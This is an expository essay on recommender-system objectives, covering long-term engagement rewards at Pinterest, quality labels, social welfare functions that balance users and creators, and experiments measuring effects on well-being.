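A company can say that it maximises retention and still rank by predicted clicks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company sets objectives. For example, a company's overall goal might be the number of active users. It might judge teams by comparing users who got new features with users who never did, over 6 to 12 months, but decide on launches from tests of a week or two. Its value formula might include only predicted responses. Long-term rewards are an attempt to include the overall goal in that formula.

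Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe how Pinterest does this. Ideally, the system would maximise

Σ γᵗ Rₜ

where R is 1 if the user comes back within some period after recommendation t, and γ makes later returns count for less. But if someone sees 200 images on Monday and returns on Thursday, nobody can say which image brought them back. The researchers therefore looked for behaviour that appears sooner and predicts returning.

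The researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent of such users go on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and the researchers looked for what these users had done differently on the day before the change. Raw counts were misleading. If someone usually clicks on 8 images out of 100 and one day clicks on 20 out of 400, their number of clicks has risen but their click rate has fallen from 8 to 5 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for the number of images seen, clicking went from a good sign to a bad one, while saving images remained a good sign. The predictions were modestly accurate, scoring 0.65 to 0.70 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

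Pinterest then rewarded a recommendation for what the user did afterwards:

reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the value of the user's next action, r₂ of the one after, and so on. If a save and a download are each worth 1, other actions are worth 0 and γ is 0.8, an image followed at once by a save and two steps later by a download earns 1 + 0.64 = 1.64. An image that the user opens before leaving the app earns nothing. The ranking model learns to predict such rewards, and Pinterest adds the predictions to its weighted sum, with weights chosen to keep immediate engagement about level.

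In tests of three to four weeks, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36 per cent. These rewards for deeper sessions also raised weekly active users by about 0.1 per cent. Rewarding engagement with subjects outside people's established interests raised the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18 per cent.

Pinterest at first penalised images that people opened and abandoned within a second. The overall figures for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users, whom Pinterest was trying to win over, were engaging less and returning less. These users decide faster, and a cut-off of half a second worked better for them. With separate cut-offs, the trends were positive for both groups. Pinterest would have kept the original penalty if it had looked only at the average or stopped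 measuring sooner.

The rewards for deeper sessions count actions in the same session, so they are less long-term than the paper's title suggests. Wang and colleagues link them to retention through correlations. Deeper actions go with longer sessions, and longer sessions go with a quicker return. People whose sessions lasted more than five minutes came back about two hours sooner than others. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is observational. An app that people find hard to put down would produce the same pattern.

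### Habit and value in returning users

Opening an app usually takes more thought than staying on it, which gives retention a clear advantage over watch time as a signal of value. But many people open an app out of habit, for example on the bus, or because a notification arrived, and some return to a network they dislike because their friends are there.

Retention can also be lower after a good recommendation than after a bad one. Someone who finds clear instructions for mending a tap may not need the app again for months, while someone who finds a bad video may be back within the hour to look for another.

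*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), another Pinterest paper, uses a more specific kind of return: going back to something you saved. This is better evidence of value than opening the app, because the person has to want that particular item. According to the paper, however, active users may come back sooner whatever they saved. Creators can also inflate saves by telling viewers to "save this for later".

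A proposal called System-2 Recommenders tries to infer benefit from the timing of returns. The name refers to the slow, deliberate kind of thinking that psychologists call System 2. The method treats the chance that a user returns as a sum:

chance of return = usual chance + effect of value + effect of impulse

A recommender could separate value from impulse by looking at when people return, assuming that the effect of value fades slowly and the effect of impulse fades fast. Suppose a good gardening video raises the daily chance of a return by 0.10, and this effect halves every two weeks. A celebrity quarrel raises it by 0.30, but the effect halves every day. After one day, the quarrel still has the larger effect, at 0.15 against about 0.095. After a week, its effect is about 0.002, while the gardening video's is about 0.07. Given enough histories of what people watched and when they came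 back, a model could estimate the two effects separately and rank videos by the slow one.

The method's assumption about fading is its weak point, because habits also last. After the Chinese bedtime campaign, treated users were still watching more late at night in the eighth week. That would count as a sign of value under this method, but it could equally be a new habit of staying up. A platform could learn more by switching off notifications for a random group of users. If many of those users stopped returning and few said they missed anything, the notifications had been producing much of the retention.

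### Quality labels

Quality labels don't depend on the viewer's behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues define a quality score as one that is the same whoever sees the item, such as a score for spam, toxicity or informativeness. Some scores come from paid raters, some from classifiers trained on the raters' labels, and some from fixed rules. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice", and Facebook has used the amount of traffic a website gets from outside Facebook.

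The best evidence that such labels help retention comes from two long tests. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook instead removed some quality terms, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of adverts, for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. In both cases, a decision made after two weeks would probably have been wrong.

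These results are more persuasive than the survey tests in one respect, because they include a real short-term loss. They still measure use rather than benefit, and they concern content that few people would defend. Labels for subtler qualities are harder to justify. *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (2026) proposes scoring videos on seven levels, from emotional stimulation to higher-order thinking, and optimising for the score explicitly. A feed ranked this way would place a lecture on grief above a video that comforts someone who is grieving. The theories of learning behind the scale, even if sound, don't establish that people should be learning every time they open an app.

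Language models make labels much cheaper. At Pinterest, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2024) used them to predict how relevant an image is to a search, drawing on captions written by another model. Relevance is fairly easy to label, since the person has typed what they want. When a model labels quality, its preferences can become the platform's policy without anyone having chosen them. A model that marks down slang would affect every post written in it if it were the only labeller, whereas one paid rater in a hundred with the same bias would affect few. X's Grok labels for "slop" carry this risk. A platform could check for such bias by having people from different backgrounds rate a sample of the posts the model labelled, then comparing the model's errors across groups of authors.

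Creators will also adapt to any label that affects their audience. In 2019, a Facebook analysis found that people in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of the most popular pages for American groups such as Christians and African Americans, mostly by reposting material that had already drawn high engagement. A score for depth would encourage similar tactics, perhaps including adding a solemn voice-over to a video with no real content. Random surveys are harder to manipulate directly, because an organised group can't choose which of its members will be asked. But creators can still work out what raises a video's score from the prediction model, which scores every video, including the vast majority that nobody was asked about.

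## From individual benefit to social welfare

Clicks, survey answers and return visits all estimate what one person gets from an item. A recommender that gives everyone their own best-scoring items ignores how those recommendations usually affect other people. Even a platform that knew exactly how much each viewer would value each item would have to weigh one viewer's benefit against another's.

Attention is limited, so recommending a famous cook's video can take a view away from a beginner. If the beginner stops making videos, the people who liked them best lose them. Posts can also harm people who never see them. Suppose a false rumour about a teacher gives each of 1,000 readers 0.01 units more enjoyment than the next-best post, and harms the teacher by 50 units. Ranking posts for each reader separately puts the rumour first, so the readers gain 10 units in total and the teacher loses 50.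 Some side effects are helpful. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, point out that an untested video may be a poor choice for the person who sees it but still provide data that helps the system choose what to show many others.

### Four ways to combine benefits

A social welfare function is a rule that combines the benefits of many people into one number to be maximised. Take two users and two possible feeds, one giving them benefits of (9, 1) and the other (5, 4):

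| Function | Calculation | (9, 1) | (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Add the benefits | 10 | 9 |
| Nash product | Multiply the benefits | 9 | 20 |
| Worst-off first | Take the smallest benefit, and break ties by the next smallest | 1 | 4 |
| Generalised Gini, weights 1 and 0.5 | Add the benefits, with less weight on larger ones | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The sum ranks (9, 1) higher, and the other three rank (5, 4) higher. In a sum, a unit of benefit counts the same whoever gets it. In a product, proportions matter, so doubling one person's benefit makes up for halving another's. If the worst-off come first, no gain to anyone else can make up for a loss to them, so (5, 4) ranks above even (1,000, 3.9).

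The generalised Gini function covers a range of positions between the sum and the worst-off rule. It sorts the benefits from smallest to largest and computes

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with w₁ = 1 and no weight larger than the one before

Equal weights give the sum of the benefits, and putting all the weight on x₁ gives the benefit of the person who benefits least. With two people, (5, 4) scores higher whenever the second weight is below 0.75.

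*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) argues for the Nash product. Two of its conditions for a good welfare function are that an outcome scores higher if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's benefits in those two. The sum of people's benefits also meets both conditions, so the choice between the sum and the product must depend on another criterion, such as how well anyone can measure the benefits.

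Minimising inequality alone would be a mistake, because it would favour benefits of (1, 1) over (5, 4), even though (5, 4) is better for both people. In *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) prove that on services that recommend people to each other, pushing for strict equality can reduce everyone's benefit to zero. They propose a weaker test, which keeps a running total of people's benefits from the worst-off to the best-off. An option fails if another option's totals are at least as high at every point and higher at one or more. The totals are 4 and 9 for (5, 4) and 3 and 9 for (6, 3), so (6, 3) fails, because it gives the worse-off person less without increasing the overall total. For (9, 1) the totals are 1 and 10. This is behind (5, 4) at the first point but ahead at the second, so both options pass and the test leaves the choice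 between them open.

### Ranking by a welfare function

Do and colleagues apply the test to users and creators together, counting a creator's exposure as their benefit. Their function is

(1 − λ) × Σ ψ(user's benefit) + λ × Σ ψ(creator's exposure)

where λ sets how much creators count, and ψ makes each extra unit worth less to those who already have a lot. If ψ is a logarithm, each sum puts outcomes in the same order as a Nash product. The algorithm starts by ranking items by their value to each user. It then works out everyone's benefit and exposure, re-sorts each user's items by a new score, mixes the result with the previous rankings and repeats. With logarithms, the new score is

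(1 − λ) × item's value to the user ÷ user's total benefit + λ ÷ creator's total exposure

Let λ be 0.5. A famous singer has an exposure of 100 and a newcomer has 20, and two listeners both value the singer at 0.9 and the newcomer at 0.8. For the listener whose total benefit is 1, the singer scores 0.455 and the newcomer 0.425. For the listener whose total benefit is 4, the singer scores 0.118 and the newcomer 0.125. The system therefore recommends the singer to the listener with the lower total benefit and the newcomer to the other.

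Helping the worst-off users can greatly reduce the total benefit. In a test on Twitter data, Do and colleagues recommended 13,000 users to each other as possible mutual followers. When they replaced the sum of users' benefits with a function that strongly favours the worst-off, the combined benefit of the bottom tenth rose from 120 to 280, but the total for all users fell from about 17,000 to 6,400. Few people would call that an obvious improvement, though the setting was extreme and milder ones reduced the total less.

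*Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) extended the method to generalised Gini functions. Unlike the earlier functions, these can produce every ranking that passes the running-total test. On music data, and on film data with 15,000 users, the new method gave better trade-offs between users' benefit and equality among items than older methods did, partly because the researchers judged it by the same measures it optimised. Both papers treated predicted preferences as the true ones.

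Dating services raise the same issue on both sides, because everyone is both a user and a recommendation. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that maximising the sum can leave many people on each side envying others' chances of being recommended, and proposes maximising a Nash product for each side instead.

### When creators can leave

A creator with too small an audience may quit, and then the platform has one fewer creator to recommend to anyone. Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, studied platforms where each creator leaves if their audience falls below a threshold. Here is a small invented case with six users and two creators, A and B:

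| Users | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
|---|---|---|
| Four fans of A | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Two fans of B | 0.2 | 1.0 |

In each round every user watches one creator, and a creator needs three viewers to continue. If the platform gives everyone their favourite, the total is 6.0 in the first round. But B has only two viewers and leaves, so B's fans have to watch A, and every later round yields 4 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.2 = 4.4. If the platform sends one fan of A to B, both creators have three viewers, and every round yields 3 × 1.0 + 0.8 + 2 × 1.0 = 5.8. After two rounds, this plan has yielded 11.6, against 10.4 for serving favourites. Over three or more rounds, serving favourites is worse even than dropping A at the start, which would yield 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 1.0 = 5.2 per round.

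Mladenov and colleagues treat the general case as a constrained matching problem. In a simplified form, the platform maximises

Σ π(u, c) × r(u, c)

subject to three constraints:

- Σ π(u, c) over all creators = 1, for each user
- π(u, c) ≤ y(c), for each user and creator
- Σ π(u, c) over all users ≥ ν(c) × y(c), for each creator

Here π(u, c) is the share of user u's requests that go to creator c, and r(u, c) is the benefit u gets from c. The threshold is ν(c), and y(c) is 1 if the platform keeps the creator and 0 otherwise. Under the constraints, the platform must fill every request, recommend only creators it keeps, and give each of them an audience of at least ν(c).

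Choosing whom to keep is the hard part because 50 creators allow about a quadrillion combinations. The researchers prove that an efficient method can always reach at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the best possible total. In their experiments, they used a faster shortcut that lets y take fractional values, solves the resulting easier problem and rounds the answer.

Simulations compared the matching method with serving users their favourites. When users clustered around popular topics, an average of 42.0 creators survived with matching, against 34.4 with favourites, and average welfare was −3.40 against −5.68, on a scale where 0 is the maximum. With topics spread evenly, 48.0 creators survived against 43.8, and average welfare was −1.23 against −2.41. The matching method also did better in larger simulations based on film ratings and Twitter follower data. Its objective counted only users'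 benefits, so more creators survived only because users were better off with them.

Some of the best-served users lost out, though their losses were smaller when each recommendation in a session mattered less than the one before. The researchers compared each user's benefit with what a platform run entirely for that user would provide. The largest shortfall was 60 per cent of average welfare when all recommendations counted equally, and 40 per cent when each counted a tenth as much as the previous one. In the second case, the platform can put a struggling creator in a later slot, where the user gives up very little.

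### Whether the loss is fair

In the six-user case, the fan of A who has to watch B loses 0.2 in each round. If the platform spared that person, B's two fans would lose 0.8 each. Welfare is higher under all four functions when this user watches B. The smallest benefit rises from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, and the product of the six benefits rises from 0.04 to 0.8. The user could still reasonably complain about always being the one who takes the loss.

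The platform can answer that complaint by sending the fans of A to B in turn, each in one round out of four. Each then gets 0.95 on average, and the total is still 5.8. This arrangement scores higher than the fixed one under both the product and the worst-off rule, but the same under the sum. So someone who thinks taking turns is fairer has a reason not to rely on the sum alone.

The choice of function matters more if A's fans get nothing from B. Sending the same person to B every time then yields 5.0, still more than 4.4, so a platform that maximised the sum would permanently leave one user with nothing. A platform using the product or the worst-off rule would not do this. Taking turns would give each of A's fans 0.75 on average, which is acceptable under all four functions. But averaging assumes that one wasted visit in four is only a quarter as bad as four wasted visits, which isn't true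 for a user who deletes the app after one bad evening.

Mladenov and colleagues suggest subtracting from the total a penalty proportional to the largest individual loss. In one version of an example they give, the plan with the best total scores 5.05, compared with 5.04 for serving favourites, but it raises the largest loss from 0.01 to 0.08. Any penalty weight above one-seventh would rank that plan below serving favourites.

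More can be lost if users can leave too, as Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues (2024) assume in *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures*. If B's fans quit whenever they are offered less than 0.5, the total after B's departure falls to 4.0, and the platform loses a third of its users. The researchers prove that serving favourites can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan, and that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best total is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their practical alternative starts with the creators who have the fewest potential viewers and gives them as many as possible. It performed well in simulations, especially where serving favourites did badly. Chains of departures do seem to happen. Huttenlocher and colleagues cite research on the streaming site Twitch, where losing a star reduced both viewing and production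 in related categories, and smaller creators of similar content put in less effort.

### Creators who respond to the rules

Mladenov and colleagues assume that the platform knows every creator's threshold. In reality, only the creator knows it, and they may have a reason to exaggerate it. Boutilier and colleagues therefore turn to mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested people who have private information.

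Suppose B says it needs four viewers when three would be enough. The platform has six viewers and would now need seven to keep both creators, so it can keep only one. Keeping A yields 4.4 and keeping B yields 5.2, so it keeps B, whose lie has doubled B's audience from three to six. Users end up with 5.2 instead of 5.8. If A tells the same lie while B is honest, the platform also keeps only B, and A loses its whole audience. Boutilier and colleagues describe this as an incentive to overstate the target, "but not by too much".

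Auctions discourage exaggeration by making people pay for what they ask for, but many content platforms can't charge creators for recommendations. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) proposes an auction in which users would bid for each other's attention, and a tax would raise the price of content with harmful side effects, such as misinformation. Under the paper's assumptions, which include that bidders don't plan ahead, nobody can expect to gain by bidding dishonestly. In simulations on artificial networks, people who post benefited 31.4 per cent more than under the comparison algorithms. This figure doesn't show whether readers would be better off. Setting the tax would also require estimating the harm to outsiders, which is difficult.

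Creators can change what they make as well as what they say. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) simulated five creators and five users, one with central tastes and four with different tastes around the edges. Users would do best if each creator served one of them. Instead, two creators competed for the central user, two served one outer user each, and the fifth hovered between the last two users without suiting either. A creator at the centre that took a small step towards a neglected user would have lost more reward than it gained. When the researchers halved the reward for pleasing the central user, the creators spread out.

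A platform can adjust such weights automatically. After each period, the method of Yao and colleagues multiplies each user group's weight by

e^(−0.5 × average benefit)

The weight of a group with an average benefit of 0.2 then rises by 35 per cent relative to that of a group with 0.8. The platform can use the weights to pay creators more for serving neglected groups, or to give more creators a chance of reaching them. In a simulation with ten groups of very unequal size, the second approach raised the average benefit of every group.

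Yao and colleagues also tested the method for three weeks on a large short-video platform, where engagement and the variety of content rose significantly. The test is useful evidence that the method can work on live traffic. But it measured benefit by likes per view, which has the usual weaknesses of engagement metrics, and three weeks gives creators little time to learn new habits. On the platform, the correlation between how often a topic was shown and how much new content creators made about it was only 0.2.

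Creators often misjudge what to make because they know less than the platform does. Someone whose videos get few views can't tell whether nobody wants the subject, whether the videos are poor, or whether too many others are making the same thing. *Content Prompting* (Prasad, Mladenov and Boutilier, 2023) proposes that the platform suggest subjects for which it predicts unmet demand. The platform has to coordinate these suggestions, because if it sends twenty people to fill one gap, most will be disappointed. So far the idea has been tested only in proof-of-concept experiments.

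Creators' responses can change the best settings for the prediction model. Platforms usually pull their estimates of each user's tastes towards zero, so that a few stray clicks don't distort them. Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, find that a platform should pull its estimates less when creators tailor their work to them. Their proof covers a simple case with one user who prefers popular content, and simulations with film ratings and Amazon reviews gave the same result. A company that tunes the strength of this pull on old data, where the content is fixed, could therefore end up with less accurate profiles than its users need.

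### Whether benefits can be compared

All these totals treat 0.8 for one person as equal to 0.8 for another. Platforms mostly measure benefit by behaviour, and some people like nearly everything they see while others like almost nothing. Suppose the second user in the first example rarely likes anything, so their figures should be ten times larger. The choice is then between (9, 10) and (5, 40). This reverses the results for both the sum, which is now higher for the second feed (45 to 19), and the worst-off rule, under which the first feed is now better (9 to 5). The second feed still has the higher Nash product, because multiplying one person's benefits by ten multiplies both products by ten.

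This is an advantage of the product, but it depends on where zero is. If everyone's benefit were 20 units higher, the products would be 29 × 21 = 609 and 25 × 24 = 600, and (9, 1) would beat (5, 4). So someone has to decide whether zero means having no feed, a chronological one, or something else. Counting each person's best possible feed as 1 would put everyone on the same scale, but this assumes that everyone has the same amount to gain. Do and colleagues call such comparisons between people critical to their method and leave the problem open.

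### Who should choose the function

Boutilier and colleagues call the choice of social welfare function "the elephant in the room". A company making this choice decides how much one person should give up for another, not just how to balance its own goals. The people affected may disagree with the trade-off and may never learn of it. Do and colleagues leave the decision to "the practitioner", who in practice would often be an engineer choosing a parameter value.

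A platform that doesn't choose a social welfare function still makes trade-offs between users. In the six-user case, simply serving favourites results in 4.4 and two badly served people, although nobody decided that this was acceptable. Writing a function down at least lets outsiders challenge it. It also forces decisions about side effects. Boutilier and colleagues see no harm in one group hearing only electro-house and another only indie folk, but they would worry if two groups never saw each other's views on an important public issue. Someone has to decide which issues matter. The platform could then subtract a penalty for the second kind of separation, or use bridging-based ranking, which favours items valued by people who usually disagree.

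Voting could take the decision out of the company's hands, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that there is no universally correct function. Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only the order of people's preferences. A method that also uses how much each person benefits avoids it, but then the benefits have to be comparable between people. Another theorem, by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, implies that people can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want. Boutilier and colleagues think this matters less in practice, because few users have the information or can do the calculations needed to lie successfully.

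A more ordinary difficulty arises if the six users vote on whether to keep B, each considering only their own benefit. If the same fan of A has to watch B every time, that fan votes against, B's two fans vote in favour, and the other three have no reason to vote, so the plan passes two to one. If A's fans take turns, all four lose a little and vote against, so the plan fails four to two. The majority rejects the fairer version to avoid losing 0.05 each, although it would spare B's two fans a loss of 0.8 each.

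The result would change if people voted before they knew whose fan they were. A random user gets an average of 0.97 per round if B stays and 0.73 after B leaves, so everyone would have reason to keep B. Deliberation is meant to get people to reason this way. A randomly chosen panel could hear from B's fans, and from outsiders such as the teacher in the rumour example, who would have no vote in a poll of users. The panel would need to see what each function would do to real feeds, since few people have an opinion about λ. Boutilier and colleagues think simulations and visual tools will be vital for this, but warn that predicting the effects of any given function is extremely complex. A panel could more easily judge particular cases, such as how much an ordinary user should give up to keep a small creator going, and engineers could then look for a function that fits the panel's judgments.

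Users could sometimes raise social welfare without waiting for the platform. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, they can do this by coordinating what they engage with, and that a platform that aims for accurate recommendations also benefits. In the six-user case, A's fans could choose to take turns watching B, but they would first need to know that B was about to leave, which the platform could tell them.

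## Measuring effects on well-being

The benefits in a social welfare function should reflect how people's lives are going. Clicks, return visits and answers to questions about single items don't measure this. For example, someone can be glad they watched each video in an evening and still end the month more anxious than they started. Researchers usually measure well-being with survey scales of mood, satisfaction or mental health.

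To show that a recommender makes people better off, a study has to compare it with an alternative, such as a chronological feed, a different ranking or no app at all. A recommender could be better for people than one of these and worse than another. The study also has to measure an outcome other than use of the app, and distinguish the app's effects on people from their reasons for using it. If lonely people open Instagram more often, heavy users will be less happy on average than light users even if the app has no effect on them.

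| Method | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test on logged data | Would the new ranking have predicted what people chose? | Whether the choice was good for them |
| Simulation | What would happen if people behaved as the model assumes? | Whether they behave that way |
| A/B test | What does a change do to some users while the others keep the old version? | What it would do if everyone had it |
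| Experience sampling | How do people feel during and after use? | What caused the feeling |
| Deactivation experiment | What changes when one person leaves? | What a better ranking would do |

In experience sampling, researchers use phones to ask people at random moments how they feel and what they are doing, so people don't have to remember a whole month. But someone who opens TikTok because they are sad will report sadness while using it, even if the videos help. The method would be much more informative if the platform first assigned people to different feeds at random.

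### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, ran the largest deactivation experiment so far, before the 2020 US election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. They offered a random 27 per cent $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for the first week only, so the groups differed for the last five weeks. In those weeks, about 90 per cent of the control group used the app on a given day, compared with 15 to 20 per cent of the deactivation group.

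Participants then reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The researchers combined the three answers into one index:

| Effect of staying away | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the index, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| New position of a user who began at the 50th percentile | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Improvement compared with an average psychological intervention | 22% | 15% |
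| Daily time on the app | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Daily time on all phone apps | −9 minutes | No clear change |

Averaged over both apps and all three feelings, the change is equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result is not significant after adjusting for the many other outcomes in the same project. Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram (0.111), while the Facebook effect was larger among people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance.

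Two of the lead researchers had published a smaller Facebook experiment, with 2,897 people, in 2020. Its participants reported spending much of the time freed from Facebook offline. The later study tracked phones and found that about three-quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. It therefore mostly compares Facebook or Instagram with alternatives such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsing. The earlier experiment also found larger benefits for people who were unhappier at the start, but the later one did not confirm this.

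Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the study, and all of them were willing to leave the platform for $25 a week. The study also took place in the weeks before a presidential election, which are unusually stressful, although politically engaged users did not gain significantly more than others.

These experiments measure the effect of leaving a platform, which may be a poor guide to the effect of changing its ranking. Suppose Facebook adds 0.10 to a person's mood through news of friends and takes away 0.16 through everything else. Leaving would then improve mood by 0.06, but a ranking that kept the news of friends and removed everything else would improve it by 0.16. A realistic change to the ranking might also do far less than leaving. If its effect were a tenth of the effect of leaving Facebook, a simple comparison would need about 436,000 survey answers in each group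 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, compared with about 4,400 for the full effect. A platform could collect that many answers, but few outside researchers could.

### What people would pay for everyone to quit

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving Instagram by themselves, while their friends still used it, and on leaving together. Students named the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. The researchers would then draw an offer at random, which would go ahead only if it was at least as high as the student's price. Students had no reason to exaggerate, because naming a higher price could only make them miss an offer worth taking.

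| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To quit alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| To quit after the other participants at their university have had an offer to quit | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| For all participants at their university to quit, themselves included | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have been better off, by their own valuation, if everyone had quit. When non-users are included, the average amount people would pay for everyone to quit rises to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram, according to the researchers' summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They call this a trap because each person has a reason to stay on an app that many would prefer not to exist.

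Bursztyn and colleagues relate the two kinds of valuation in an equation:

value of access = value of the app's existence − value of being a non-user while others use it

For TikTok, the averages are 55 = −24 − (−79). The average user therefore values being the one person without TikTok at −$79, and being the one person without Instagram at −$53.

This undermines a common way of estimating the value of social media. Economists have asked people how much they would need to be paid to give up an app, and treated that amount as the app's benefit to them. The amount does measure the value of access while everybody else stays on the app. But the baseline is life as the only non-user, which the app itself may have made worse. If an app made non-users feel more excluded, it would appear to create more value, because people would demand more money to leave.

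The students put a large positive value on keeping map apps, even when asked about everyone giving them up, so they did not simply dislike their phones. Among users who wanted the whole network to quit, 40 per cent on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

The evidence covers only students, and the collective deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. Participants put the chance of this at about 45 per cent for Instagram. However, those who thought it more likely placed a lower value on the app's existence, so doubt that the deactivation would happen probably does not explain the result.

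The −$79 is also hard to reconcile with the deactivation experiments, where people who quit alone felt slightly better. Students may have more to lose socially than adults who would leave for $25 a week. People may overestimate how bad missing out will be, a possibility that Bursztyn and colleagues don't rule out. Or they may care about being included for reasons that a question about happiness doesn't capture.

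### Benefits from personalised rankings

The clearest evidence that recommenders help people comes from shopping, where economists can estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what they pay. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, by Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), used a large randomised experiment at an online retailer and found that customers searched and bought more with personalised rankings than with a single bestseller list. The researchers used a model of how people search to infer what the retailer was optimising. They found that its algorithm gave some weight to profit but still raised consumer surplus substantially.

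*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a two-year experiment with 9 million customers of the furniture retailer Wayfair. Customers who saw personalised rankings were 10 per cent less likely to return what they bought, and 2.3 per cent more likely to buy again in the same category, than those who saw bestsellers. The paper also estimates that consumer welfare would fall from $25 to $18 if the personalisation algorithm could use only the last seven days of browsing.

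These gains could shrink when sellers respond. In a study of hotel rankings, the economist Aaron Kaye finds that personalisation helps consumers if prices stay the same but leaves them worse off once hotels adjust their prices.

Shopping is easier to study than a social feed because products have prices and can be returned. Returns give retailers a record of purchases that customers regret, but users can't return time they regret spending on a feed. Film services fall in between. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a Netflix experiment in which better recommendations increased viewing by replacing poorly matched hits with less famous titles that suited people better. This may have benefited viewers, but an earlier Netflix study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), makes no precise claims about consumer welfare because the same choices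 could have several explanations with different implications for welfare.

### Regret from the user's side

In much recommender research, "regret" means the reward a system loses while it is still learning which items work. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, define it by what the user loses:

regret = benefit of the best available option − benefit of the recommended option

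Benefits are measured after subtracting drawbacks such as travel. If a restaurant across town is worth 8 but the journey reduces that by 4, and a café nearby is worth 5 after accounting for the walk, recommending the restaurant causes a regret of 1. The system makes a recommendation only if the expected regret is below a set limit.

The test of the rule used 250 simulated travellers choosing outings over 60 days. A simulation can run the same day with and without the recommender, which is impossible in real life. With ordinary recommendations, 39.7 per cent of travellers ended up worse off than if they had chosen for themselves. With the regret rule, this fell to 31.3 per cent, a cut of about a fifth, which the paper's conclusion overstates as "roughly 30%". The system withheld 45 per cent of its recommendations.

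The formula sets a demanding standard because people rarely find the best available option on their own, so a suggestion can fall short of the best and still be better than what the user would have picked. In the simulation, stricter limits reduced the average benefit because travellers went back to their own, worse choices.

Nobody has tried the rule on a feed, where users mainly give up time. A platform would have to estimate what each user would otherwise have done, perhaps by withholding recommendations in random sessions and later asking users how they spent the time. Uğurel and Yabe expect ethical and commercial objections to doing this at scale, though Wayfair switched personalisation off for a random group for two years.

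### Why an A/B test can differ from a full launch

A platform needs to know the difference in well-being between giving everyone the new ranking and giving everyone the old one. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this kind of difference the global treatment effect. An A/B test of mood or life satisfaction seems to avoid most of the problems above, because it compares two rankings directly, with real people and random assignment. However, the gap it measures between two groups on the same platform can be quite different from the global treatment effect.

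One reason is the length of the tests. A test at Alibaba similar to Wayfair's lasted seven hours, according to Korganbekova and Zuber. When Facebook sent some users far fewer notifications, they used it less at first, but after a year they were using it more and were more satisfied, according to Meta's analysts (*Analytics at Meta*, 2023).

Users also affect one another. A hypothetical new feed that puts friends' parties at the top adds 2 points to the well-being of each person who has it. It also makes parties a bigger topic of conversation, which lowers everyone's well-being, including that of people without the feed, by 0.05 points for each per cent of users who have it.

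| Share with the new feed | Change for people who have it | Change for people who don't | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1.95 | −0.05 | +2 |
| 50% | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2 |
| 100% | −3 | – | – |

The test shows a gain of 2 points at either size, but a full launch makes everyone 3 points worse off. A larger test would measure the same effect, because the harm falls equally on both groups. The company would notice the harm only if it also tracked whether both groups were getting worse.

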